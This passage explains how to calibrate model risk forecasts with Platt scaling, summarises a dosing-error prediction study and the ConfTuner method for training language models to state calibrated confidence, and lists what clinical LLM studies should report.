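When a model gives a number, the hospital can calibrate it before assigning a label. A common method, Platt scaling, fits the same kind of line that Ay and colleagues used to test calibration in the brain haemorrhage study, then uses it to correct each forecast. Their line for the third phase would change a forecast of 70% to about 62%. The correction is larger when the original forecasts are too extreme, as the token probabilities in Bigan and Dufour's study were. For example, an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.3 would change 99% to 80% and 1% to 20%. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so software has to change them slightly first, perhaps to 0.1% and 99.9%.

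Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026) show in *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* how much calibration can change the labels. They combined two classifiers to predict, before a clinical trial began, whether it would have an unusually high rate of dosing errors. One classifier used facts such as the number of participants, and the other used the trial's description. Both were trained for this task, unlike a general language model asked for a forecast, and each "case" is a whole trial, but the calibration method would work for any model that gives a number.

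The researchers fitted Platt scaling on one set of trials and tested it on 6,318 trials that finished later. They set the band edges in advance at 2%, 5% and 10%, roughly half, one and two times the base rate.

| Label and band | Before: trials | Before: event rate | After: trials | After: events | After: event rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, below 2% | 401 | 0% | 3,547 | 22 | 0.6% (0.4 to 0.9%) |
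| Moderate, 2% to under 5% | 1,773 | 0.3% | 948 | 26 | 2.7% (1.9 to 4.0%) |
| High, 5% to under 10% | 953 | 0.8% | 738 | 58 | 7.9% (6.1 to 10.0%) |
| Very high, 10% or more | 3,191 | 9.3% | 1,085 | 204 | 18.8% (16.6 to 21.2%) |

Hêche and colleagues published the counts needed to calculate the intervals. Before calibration, the model labelled half of all trials Very high, and the event rate among trials labelled High was far below that label's band. After calibration, every observed rate was inside its band. The AUC stayed at 0.862, but the Brier score fell from 0.090 to 0.041. Ignoring the model and forecasting the base rate for every trial would have scored 0.047, which is better than the uncalibrated forecasts but worse than the calibrated ones.

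Calibration can also change which trials get inspected. The Very high label covered 296 of the 310 problem trials before calibration and 204 afterwards. A regulator that inspected only Very high trials would miss 92 more problem trials but make about 2,100 fewer inspections. Calibration left the ranking of trials unchanged, so the regulator can still catch most of the problem trials by choosing a lower threshold. If it inspected every trial with a calibrated risk of 2% or more, it would find 288 problem trials with 2,771 inspections.

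The hospital can move its bands later, as with any saved probability, but it should still check the event rates by group. In Hêche and colleagues' study, the event rate among trials labeled High was 10.0% for early-stage trials and 6.3% for late-stage ones. With only 5 events among the 50 early-stage trials, that difference could easily be chance.

### Training a model to state calibrated numbers

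Researchers with access to a model's weights can also train it to give better numbers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this with a version of the Brier score. They read the probability q that the model gives to each possible confidence c from 0 to 100%, and train it to reduce

Σ q × (outcome − c)²

where the outcome is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

This rewards the model for putting all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. If that chance is 20%, a model that always writes 20% has an expected loss of 0.16. A model that writes 0% half the time and 40% otherwise also averages 20%, but its expected loss is 0.20.

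Training Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 examples from one set of questions reduced its average ECE on five sets from 0.28 to 0.11. Qwen2.5 7B improved less, from 0.38 to 0.29. Li and colleagues also trained Llama to estimate whether GPT-4o's answers were right, and its estimates had an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own. This approach could help people who use commercial models they can't retrain.

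Training on numbers also improved how well the models ranked their answers with the words high, medium and low. Llama's average AUC with these words rose from 0.57 to 0.65. Li and colleagues didn't measure the words' calibration because the words had no defined probabilities, so anyone using them would still need to measure a rate for each. Li and colleagues also let the trained model hedge in its own words and had GPT-4o convert each hedge into a percentage. Wang and Zhang list this approach as an alternative to a fixed table. The average ECE of these percentages was 0.15, somewhat worse than that of the numbers the trained model wrote itself.

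All these tests concern confidence in answers. The same formula would work for patients if the outcome were coded as 1 for those who had the event and 0 for the rest, but the hospital would need many patients with known outcomes. It would also have to test the fitted formula on other patients, since a good score on the training data doesn't guarantee calibration.

### What a study should report

Readers can't reuse a measured rate unless they know how the researchers obtained it. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems for medical studies. It extends TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for clinical prediction models. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should explain any classification and how they chose its thresholds, specify how they measured performance, including calibration,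 and describe any recalibration. Researchers could meet these three requirements with an AUC, a calibration plot and a reason for their thresholds, without reporting how many patients labelled High had the event.

Many studies omit even the prompt. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review that applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist to studies of kidney medicine, found that they often left out details of the model and the prompts. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight studies of cancer chatbots. None of them published its prompts in full, and only one mentioned a reporting guideline for language models. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen (2026) have since added another checklist in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*.

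A study of risk labels should publish the exact prompt, the model version and the dates on which the researchers used it. It should define the event and the period, state any band edges and whether the prompt included them, and give the base rate. It should also include a table of events by label. For the example of 1,000 patients, with a base rate of 10%, the table would be:

| Label | Patients | Events | Event rate | 95% Wilson interval |
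|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 21 | 3% | 2.0 to 4.5% |
| Moderate | 200 | 30 | 15% | 10.7 to 20.6% |
| High | 100 | 49 | 49% | 39.4 to 58.7% |

From these counts, readers can calculate the AUC, the Brier score for any conversion table, and each label's likelihood ratio.
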